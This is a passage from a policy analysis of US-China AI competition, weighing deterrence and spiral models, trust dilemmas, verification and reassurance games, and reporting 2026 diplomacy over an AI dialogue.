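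The red line in nuclear deterrence is obvious, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, consider this one reason nuclear deterrence works. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that cyberattacks on power grids have no exact red line either, and that nobody has yet taken down the American grid. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state has little to gain by crippling a foreign grid in peacetime, whereas AI research brings profits and power all the way up to the red line.

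### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold accepts MAIM's logic but doubts that governments could see enough to apply it. Chips, data centres and the amount of computation are the easiest things to watch, but progress can come from better algorithms instead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors and senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. The number of separate laboratories working on advanced AI stretches intelligence services further, and spying to monitor them looks much like spying to steal their work.

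Arnold worries most about how uncertainty affects two governments when both are aware of it. If government A thinks that government B believes A is close to superintelligence, A will expect B to attack and may decide to strike first. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral", and it can happen even if neither government is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to organise the threats and attach them to inspections. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world where states would not otherwise consider sabotage. It is a weaker answer to those who prefer an agreement that begins with inspections, because under MAIM states would make threats before they had a clear view of each other's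 AI projects.

Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument. For simplicity, he took the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it. He broke the case for MAIM into three claims, each of which assumes that the previous ones are true:

- China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent likely).
- China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
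- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as proposed. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. If China does attack, the chance that the United States does not back down is 40 per cent. The percentages are one researcher's judgements, but they show that an argument for deterrence can imply a large risk of the outcome that the spiral model predicts.

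### What happens when a state protects its project?

A state that fears sabotage will probably try to protect itself, perhaps by improving its cyber defences, guarding its staff and moving equipment into stronger buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could remove the less severe ways to enforce the threat. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer work, only missiles are left, and a dispute that might have started with a corrupted training run could start with an air raid.

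Hendrycks and Khoja see hardening partly as a benefit, because it uses up money that the rival would otherwise spend on research. They add that if a rival hardens its project, refuses to negotiate and ignores early sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Refusing to negotiate is evidence of such intentions, but hardening is much weaker evidence, because a state that only wanted security would also protect its data centres if attacked. Officials who took hardening as proof of aggression would be contributing to a spiral.

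Concealment could make the mistake worse. A threatened state may spread its work across small sites, or release false information to appear less advanced than it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that knows a rival has started hiding its work, wrongly concludes that a data centre is training the most advanced model yet, and considers firing missiles at the site.

They also expect any deterrence of this kind to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let a state train a dangerous model without a large data centre for rivals to target. They still do not reject deterrence, because it could buy time for safety research and negotiations, and an unrestrained race carries its own risk of nuclear war. They say they cannot determine which risk is greater.

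Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was plainly improving itself rapidly. If they are right, threats of force would be least believable early on, when there is still time to negotiate, and most believable when a mistake would be most dangerous.

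### A race or a trust dilemma?

The debate over MAIM is about whether a threat can make racing unattractive, but Katzke and Futerman ask whether racing is attractive even without one. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

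If advanced AI would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, rivals have a reason to attack before any state succeeds. A state that works in the open to avoid an attack will probably have its research stolen, so it gains no lasting lead. A decisive advantage also implies a very rapid jump in the AI's ability, which leaves little time to keep the system under control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people power over their own country as well as foreign ones, and Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

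They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too, but prefers to race if the other is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table compares three sets of payoffs. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before a state does better by holding back too.

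| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Holding back pays if the rival's restraint is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (the case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never pays |
| Trust dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

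Only the order of the payoffs matters much, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of their own figures. Still, the last column shows why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect. The better mutual restraint is compared with racing, the less certain a state has to be that its rival is complying. Katzke and Futerman even suggest that the prospect of war might be enough to enforce restraint.

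Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their trust dilemma in three steps. They first lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because a race carries many risks. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory might not bring dominance. After these two steps, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint is indifferent between racing and holding back. It prefers to hold back only after the third step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the dangers. Their result therefore depends partly on whether cooperation can work, which depends largely on verification.

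### When the winner takes everything

Other models leave much less room for trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* measures a state's security as:

own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

Here ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose ψ is 1 and a pause would lower a state's capability from 10 to 8. If its rival races, the state scores −2 by pausing and 0 by racing. If its rival pauses, the state scores 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so learning that the rival will pause does not change the state's best choice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) justifies the formula by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it leaves out the main benefit of a joint pause.

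*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include catastrophe, and is still pessimistic about deterrence. It compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

In this formula, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction if it does not, and I is the initial cost. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and π at 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 9,100 to justify a strike. The harder it is to disarm the enemy, the safer both sides are. In the AGI race, however, a state that has lost cannot retaliate. Waiting does not protect it either, because it too is ruined if the winner loses control of its AGI.

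MAIM is meant to let states retaliate before a rival gains a decisive advantage, while they can still do damage. A promise of restraint from the leading state cannot easily replace that threat. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said or did beforehand would bind it once it had such an advantage, because the usual international pressure would no longer work.

Which model applies depends largely on which of these payoffs states face. The deterrence model fits the prisoner's dilemma in the table. A state there races however much it trusts its rival, so reassurance alone achieves nothing and the regime needs a penalty. An expected penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever its rival does.

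In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's trust dilemma, a state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back expects a payoff of 2.5 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it holds back. Suppose a threat from the rival lowers that estimate to 20 per cent. The state now expects 1 from holding back and 1.4 from racing. Unless the threat also carries an expected penalty for racing of more than 0.4, it starts the race it was meant to prevent, as the spiral model predicts. Proof that the rival was holding back would have worked better.

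Roussel and colleagues show how one situation can turn into the other. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses works more slowly and completely safely, and may still win. The important quantity is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured as a multiple of the gain from winning safely. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two states that are level with each other. "Winner's advantage" runs from 0, where the loser is no worse off than the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

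| Situation | Both race if the harm is below | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause in any case if the harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is half as large | 0.3 | 0.3 to 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but superintelligence may not be feasible | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

Even a winner-takes-all race can therefore be a trust dilemma if leaders think losing control would be a few times worse than winning would be good. Someone who regards human extinction as a real possibility would put the harm far above 8.9, while a government that expects an AI accident to be merely expensive and embarrassing would put it below 1.6 and race.

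The results change when one state is well ahead. The leader may then pause because it can do so without losing its lead, while the laggard races because neglecting safety is its only chance of catching up. A regime would have to threaten the laggard and reassure the leader, although its designers might easily have expected the leader to be the problem.

Roussel and colleagues believe leaders' estimates of the harm are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence is indirect at best, since a government can found a safety institute and still think losing to a rival is the greater danger. The model also treats the race as a single decision, but real governments would keep watching each other and could change course.

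### What verification can change

The prospect of a decisive lead that widens itself favours the spiral model more than any other feature of advanced AI, because it gives even a peaceful state a reason to race early and on weak evidence. Fear of losing control of AI most favours restraint. Modest threats can work on a government that has this fear, and good evidence about a rival can work without threats. The deterrence model fits a government that lacks the fear and wants dominance for its own sake, and the enforcement regime then needs a penalty large enough to match a very large prize.

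Verification can help outsiders distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one and give them earlier warning, the two factors that most affect how often a regime threatens an innocent state. It can also change what a state expects to happen if it holds back, which decides the outcome in a trust dilemma. It cannot make the prize smaller or a model easier to control. Inspectors must also work quickly because a lead compounds, and a check that takes three months is of little use against a project that needs two.

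The kind of information also matters. Roussel and colleagues expect states to be more willing to pause if they are less sure who is ahead, and they cite earlier work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress made disaster more likely. An inspection that confirms a rival is under the limit would build trust, but one that also reveals how close the rival is to a breakthrough could restart the race. Inspectors would therefore do better to report whether a state is complying rather than how good its models are.

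## How do the United States and China read each other's intentions on AI?

Neither the United States nor China lets the other's inspectors check its AI projects, so each government has to infer the other's intentions from its speeches, spending, spying and past conduct. Analysts disagree about what those intentions are, and whether a threat would restrain or alarm either country depends on which analysts are right.

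### Would China sign an agreement and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take a very harsh view of China's intentions. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who founds semiconductor companies. They regard China as a revisionist power, one that wants to remake the world order in its own favour, and give two reasons why it supports AI arms control.

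Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to avoid any AI agreement with China, develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the means to keep up. They argue that Beijing "intends to cheat", because American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China trails in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

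Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is mostly historical. Germany broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the other signatories knew and did nothing. The Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms control treaties, and China, they argue, has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while evading the obligations. These precedents make cheating plausible, but Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or official on plans to break an AI agreement. The German case also supports a different conclusion from theirs. They blame the failure at Versailles on a lack of political will to enforce the treaty, which on the deterrence model is a reason to enforce the next treaty properly.

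They answer that nobody could verify an AI treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no difference. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits how people use AI, but it is weaker against the draft treaty described earlier, which relies on counting chips and computation. Their own policy has a similar weakness, because the United States can deny China hardware only if it can track where the hardware goes.

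The spiral model also fits China's position behind the United States. A state that is behind has reason to fear the leader and would want limits on the leader, whether or not it planned to follow them itself. In July 2025, for example, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a way for Beijing to write the rules and delay its rivals, but a government that feared living under American rules might have proposed the same thing.

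### A mixture of aims

Jacob Stokes, a former national security aide in the Obama administration, reached a less definite conclusion in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He used four interpretations of Chinese policy to assess how far China is pursuing AGI, and thought the best description was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and Stokes thought it might never do so.

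He also doubted that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less to gain from a forbidden training run than participants in the debate over MAIM usually assume. But American warnings could change their minds. If they hear their main rival describe AGI as the decisive prize and discuss how to keep China from winning it, they may come to value AGI more.

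Stokes wanted diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, but he also wanted the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China got it first. A report by his colleague Daniel Remler, included in the think tank CNAS's digest *Sharper* (2026), treats advanced Chinese AI as a growing threat to American security regardless of which country is ahead. Remler wants policymakers to measure that danger directly and stop thinking in terms of a race.

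### Is China mainly seeking security?

The case for seeing China as a security seeker starts with President Trump's statement that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government that is some months behind and hears this has a defensive reason to speed up its own AI and to seek limits on everyone's.

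The American belief that China is racing on AI may also be poor evidence about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea spread among American officials, partly through lobbying by AI companies that stood to gain from it. The companies' interest is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not show that the belief is false.

Dodge and Hochberg point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. Frightened states spy as well as ambitious ones, so spying like this does not show whether China is acting out of fear or ambition.

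China's policy toward Taiwan is harder to explain as a search for safety. China has threatened to take the island by force, and Dodge and Hochberg write that it is planning an invasion. Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory, so it would not see itself as expansionist, just as Argentina did not see itself that way over the Falklands, though China's neighbours may reasonably disagree. In Glaser's terms, China could be greedy about Taiwan and insecure about AI, in which case neither a threat nor reassurance would be enough alone. Taiwan's chip factories also connect the two issues.

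The table applies the two models to each view of China. The predictions in the last two columns are inferences, except for cheating, which Dodge and Hochberg expect.

| View of China | Likely conduct under an AI agreement | Likely effect of an enforcement threat |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist power that feels safe | Cheats where it expects no penalty | Restrains it if detection and punishment are likely |
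| Mixed aims, with AGI not yet a guiding goal | Keeps limits that cost its economy little | A modest penalty may be enough, but the threat may make AGI look more valuable |
| Security seeker | Complies if it can check that the United States does too | Adds to its fear unless the penalty also binds the United States |
| Greedy about Taiwan and insecure about AI | Complies only if it feels safe and expects a penalty | Raises both the price of cheating and the reason for it |

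### How do Chinese writers read American aims?

Official Chinese statements in the autumn of 2026 were mostly cordial, but they revealed little about what Beijing thought the United States wanted, because a government might use such language whether or not it trusted the other side. In September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it, Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

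Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), its writers talked to a former OpenAI engineer, a Californian state senator and people involved in unofficial talks between the two countries. They concluded that both governments were willing to cooperate and that the prospects had improved within a few months. They also insisted that China should take a full part in discussions of AI and that more countries should be heard, which suggests some worry that the United States would otherwise write the rules.

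Chinese scholars also have to decide which American statements to believe. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, Sun, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, says many Chinese scholars find Trump's written strategy documents useful but incomplete, because the president's instincts, a crisis or the chance of a bargain can quickly change the policy. He was discussing American strategy in general, and the war with Iran in particular, rather than AI. Anyone who sees American policy this way will put limited trust in a written American promise to leave a compliant China alone, and may also doubt a written American threat.

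A Chinese analyst could conclude from American officials' statements that the United States wants to dominate, or that it wants a lead because it would feel unsafe without one. Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy, by contrast, describes a "decent peace" that would favour Americans but that China could accept. American analysts face much the same question about China.

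### The argument over striking data centres

In late summer 2026, an American proposal set off an exchange that made each side's suspicions unusually visible. In his August report for CNAS, Stokes recommended that American officials rehearse intervening to keep China from getting AGI, so they would know when and how they might do it. The report's summary does not mention military strikes.

The Chinese news site Guancha described Stokes's views in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. According to Guancha, the measures he listed in the report ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system. They included preventive strikes before China had AGI. At an online event on the subject, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what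 intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

Reports differ on whether he spoke on 3 or 4 September. The 3rd is almost certainly right, because Guancha published its article early on the morning of the 4th in China and placed the event on Thursday, the 3rd.

Guancha's headline translates as "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". "Extremely reckless" echoes an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha said that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. It accused some American politicians and analysts of trying to turn a technological question into a military one.

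Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, went further in a post on 5 September, which the Taiwanese news site yam News summarised. He argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American mainland. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. He refused to dismiss Stokes's ideas as one man's fantasy, because Stokes had worked in government. He thought some American strategists might see military force as a last resort for keeping America's technological lead.

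Hu said he did not want a war. He thought only the prospect of terrible losses would keep the United States from attacking. He was using the deterrence model to justify the kind of arming that the spiral model warns about. Stokes may have seen his own proposal as preparation for a danger, and he accepted that strikes could lead to general war. An American who read only Hu's reply would still find a prominent Chinese commentator calling for attacks on American soil.

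Both men were outside government, but their careers made it easy for foreigners to suspect otherwise. Stokes does not set American policy, and Hu does not command China's missiles. Each government knows this about its own commentator but may be less sure about the other's.

### The governments kept talking

Three weeks later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House released its account on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day.

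The United States and China used different terms when they announced their AI dialogue, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly branding, but it could cause confusion in a crisis, because a warning about an "SI incident" might concern an ordinary software agent rather than what researchers mean by superintelligence. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

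The dialogue between the United States and China on AI would probably have gone ahead even if nobody had mentioned bombing. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their representatives in May to set up a channel for further talks, more than three months before Stokes's report appeared. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit. These dates support neither the deterrence nor the spiral reading of the episode, though anyone who already believes in one of the models can fit the episode to it. An official who trusts the deterrence model could say that talk of strikes made Beijing take negotiation seriously, while one who trusts the spiral model could say that it produced calls for more nuclear weapons and that the two governments then had to calm things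 down.

There was also no enforcement threat for either model to explain. Stokes, an analyst, proposed an exercise but attached no demand that China could obey or refuse. Hu's reply was commentary. A useful test would need a threat from the American government, followed by a change in the Chinese government's behavior. Even an increase in China's nuclear arsenal after September would prove little, because China was already expanding it quickly.

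The episode is better evidence of how quickly an idea can become more definite as people repeat it. By the morning after the event, a recommendation to test when the United States might intervene had become a headline about a plan to attack China. Guancha noted that this was not government policy, but Hu gave his readers a reason to discount the caveat. If an AI regime's staff studied the use of force as a distant last resort and their paper leaked, the countries named in it might react the same way.

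### The November meetings

In a speech on 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue partly as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent announced no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

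Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, without going into exactly what it means. The United States had tightened controls on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, and the two leaders did not resolve that dispute.

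The next day, Bessent reported one concrete result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This may help prevent accidents, but it reveals little about either side's aims. Guancha had already described human control of military AI as China's long-standing position, so Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing.

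It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met again. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next session as set for that month. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from a separate session.

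A person close to the Chinese negotiators had told Yuyuan Tantian that there was too little time in September and that concrete issues would have to wait until November. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents each must report and how quickly, and how to deal with a country that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would be very mild, and a commentary in state media does not bind Beijing to accept one. But the penalty would be an enforcement threat that applied to both countries.

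## What would tell an AI regime which model it faces?

Speeches and summits have not made clear what the United States and China want from AI, so an AI regime would have to judge states mainly by what they do. But a security seeker and an expansionist state may both respond to a threat by hiding chips and hardening their sites.

### How much one action reveals

The earlier estimates of what hidden work reveals relied on Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for working out how far new evidence should change an opinion. To use it, officials need to estimate how likely the state was to be expansionist before it acted, and how likely each type of state would be to act this way. The new chance that the state is expansionist is:

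(earlier chance that it is expansionist × chance that an expansionist state acts this way) ÷ (chance that a state of either type acts this way)

Suppose the regime thinks that a state is equally likely to be expansionist or a security seeker, and that 80 per cent of expansionist states and 70 per cent of security seekers would hide chips after a threat. If the state hides chips, the chance that it is expansionist is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 53 per cent. The discovery should therefore raise the regime's estimate by only 3 percentage points, even though it may cause alarm.

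Suppose the regime offers to suspend its threat if the state admits inspectors to all its large data centres. The table assumes that security seekers would accept much more often than expansionist states. All the percentages are illustrative.

| What the state does | Chance if it is a security seeker | Chance if it is expansionist | Chance that it is expansionist, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
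| Hides chips after a threat | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Does not hide chips | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Accepts intrusive inspection | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Refuses it | 40% | 85% | 68% |

An offer of inspection reveals more because security seekers and expansionist states respond to it so differently. A perfect signal would be an action that every security seeker would take and no expansionist state would. No real action meets that standard, so a regime has to look for those that come closest.

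### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd used game theory to work out when such a signal exists. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players are. Yoder and Haynes set out a version of his game with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

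Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In an AI agreement, cooperating might mean keeping to a compute limit and defecting secretly breaking it. Each player is either benign, like a security seeker, or hostile, like an expansionist state, and knows only its own type.

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
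| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Two benign players are in a stag hunt, while two hostile players are in a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt has the same order of payoffs as the trust dilemma in the debate over AI racing.

Trust, written t, is the chance that the other player is benign. If the game has only one round and other benign players cooperate, a benign player who cooperates gets 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, which averages 3t − 1. Defecting gets t on average, so cooperating is worthwhile only if t is at least one half. If t is lower, two benign players will both defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

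### Why the first step must be neither too small nor too large

Kydd's solution is to play a first round for lower stakes. Let α be the value of the first round as a fraction of the second's. Suppose each player takes cooperation in the first round as proof that the other is benign, and defection as proof that it is hostile. If both cooperate, they will then trust each other in the second round.

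A benign player with low trust expects α(3t − 1) from cooperating in the first round and 2t from the second, because it will then cooperate with any partner that has proved benign. If it defects in the first round, it expects αt from that round and nothing from the second, because nobody will trust it. It therefore prefers to cooperate in the first round if α is at most 2t ÷ (1 − 2t).

A hostile player gets 2αt by defecting at once. If it pretends to be benign instead, it gets α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, when it betrays any partner who believed it. It therefore prefers to defect at once if α is at least 2t. Only benign players cooperate when α lies between these two limits.

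At a trust of 0.2, the first round must be worth between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second. The table shows each player's expected payoff over both rounds at that level of trust.

| First-round stakes (α) | Benign: cooperate first | Benign: defect first | Hostile: cooperate first | Hostile: defect first | Who wants to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Both types |
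| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Only the benign player |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | Neither type |

A hostile player will take a first step that is too small, because it gives up little and gains a trusting victim, while even a benign player is afraid to take one that is too large. These two limits reproduce the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for their experiment. For example, at a trust of one third, the first step separates hostile from benign players at stakes of 0.8 and 1 but not at 0.6. At stakes of 2, a benign player is indifferent, which Yoder and Haynes count as a case where nobody cooperates.

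In Kydd's game, some cooperative gestures are both convincing and safe enough to make at any level of trust above zero. Offensive realists had argued that no such gestures exist. The range of workable sizes narrows quickly as trust falls, from between 0.8 and 4 at a trust of 0.4 to between 0.2 and 0.25 at a trust of 0.1. A regime facing a very suspicious state would have to choose the size of its first step almost exactly right, without knowing how suspicious the state was.

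### What people did in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were.

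The signal worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players' share of cooperative first moves rose from under 60 per cent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players' trust in a partner also rose more when that partner had cooperated at higher stakes. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

They still cooperated much less than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, second-round cooperation among benign pairs peaked at just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. With an initial trust of two thirds, it peaked at 54 per cent. With a trust of one third, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance, but the experiment is evidence against that in practice.

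Part of the reason was that players were too pessimistic. When cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, benign players still defected 43 per cent of the time. At a trust of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91 and defecting earned $0.65. The benign players who defected also learned less from their partners. When they saw a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Experience did not noticeably change how people played.

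The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers might behave more rationally. But unlike governments, the students knew the exact odds and payoffs and could see their partner's move unambiguously. If so many benign players defected under those conditions, a regime should be slow to treat a state's refusal to take a first cooperative step as proof of ambition.

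### When the prize is a decisive lead

The high stakes of AI create another difficulty. In Kydd's game, the first step has to be worth a substantial fraction of what comes later. At a trust of 0.2, a state that might later gain dominance over its rivals would have to risk something worth at least 40 per cent of that dominance before its cooperation meant anything. A pledge to share safety tests would be far too small. Testing a state's intentions this way is therefore more useful early, while the next step in AI is still worth a limited amount.

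*Demonstrating Restraint* finds a similar problem in how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Governments often try to show good faith by accepting a loss they cannot recover. But an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, because it expects to dominate them later. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 100 to a restrained state and 300 to an aggressive one. Both would give up as much as 100, but only the aggressive state would give up more. A very large sacrifice of this type could even suggest that the state is aggressive.

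A deposit that the state recovers by behaving well is more promising. If a state would gain 200 from aggression but forfeit a deposit of 250, it loses 50 by attacking, while a restrained state gets its deposit back. The draft treaty's supervised data centres would work a little like this, since the coalition could disable the chips of a member that broke the rules. However, no deposit is likely to match the value of lasting dominance, and a state that became dominant might take its deposit back.

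Test results can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a country's leaders and their aims may change, especially once overwhelming power is within reach. If a security seeker had a 10 per cent chance each year of turning expansionist, the estimated probability that a state is expansionist would rise from 20 per cent after a successful inspection to 42 per cent three years later, without any new evidence.

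Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states generally find it harder to demonstrate peaceful aims than to demonstrate resolve. A rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because opposition could end its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its aims or its weak position. Resolve is easier to show because a state willing to fight while weak will be even more willing when strong. Public promises are also less useful for showing peaceful aims than for showing resolve, since voters seldom punish leaders for breaking a promise to a rival.

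### Four tests for an AI regime

A regime could still learn something from how a state responds to well-chosen offers and from when it builds. The table shows how each type would likely behave on four tests. Glaser's insecure expansionist state would be the hardest to identify, because it might behave like a security seeker until it felt safe.

| Test | Security seeker | Expansionist state | How a state could fake a good result |
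|---|---|---|---|
| A small limit that binds its rivals too | Accepts, and keeps to it while they do | Refuses, or accepts and looks for ways around it | Accept a limit on something it does not need, or split one large training run into several |
| An offer of inspection | Accepts if its rivals do too and its secrets are safe | Refuses, delays or offers selected sites | Tidy up the declared sites and work elsewhere |
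| A suspended threat | Slows down and stops hiding | Uses the pause to get ahead | Wait until the pause is over |
| The timing of its build-up | Builds after threats or a rival's advances, and slows when they ease | Builds before any threat and continues after it ends | Order chips early and present their arrival as a response |

#### A small limit on both sides

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a limited step the United States and China might take together. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. This would give both sides warning while exposing them to less risk than a cap.

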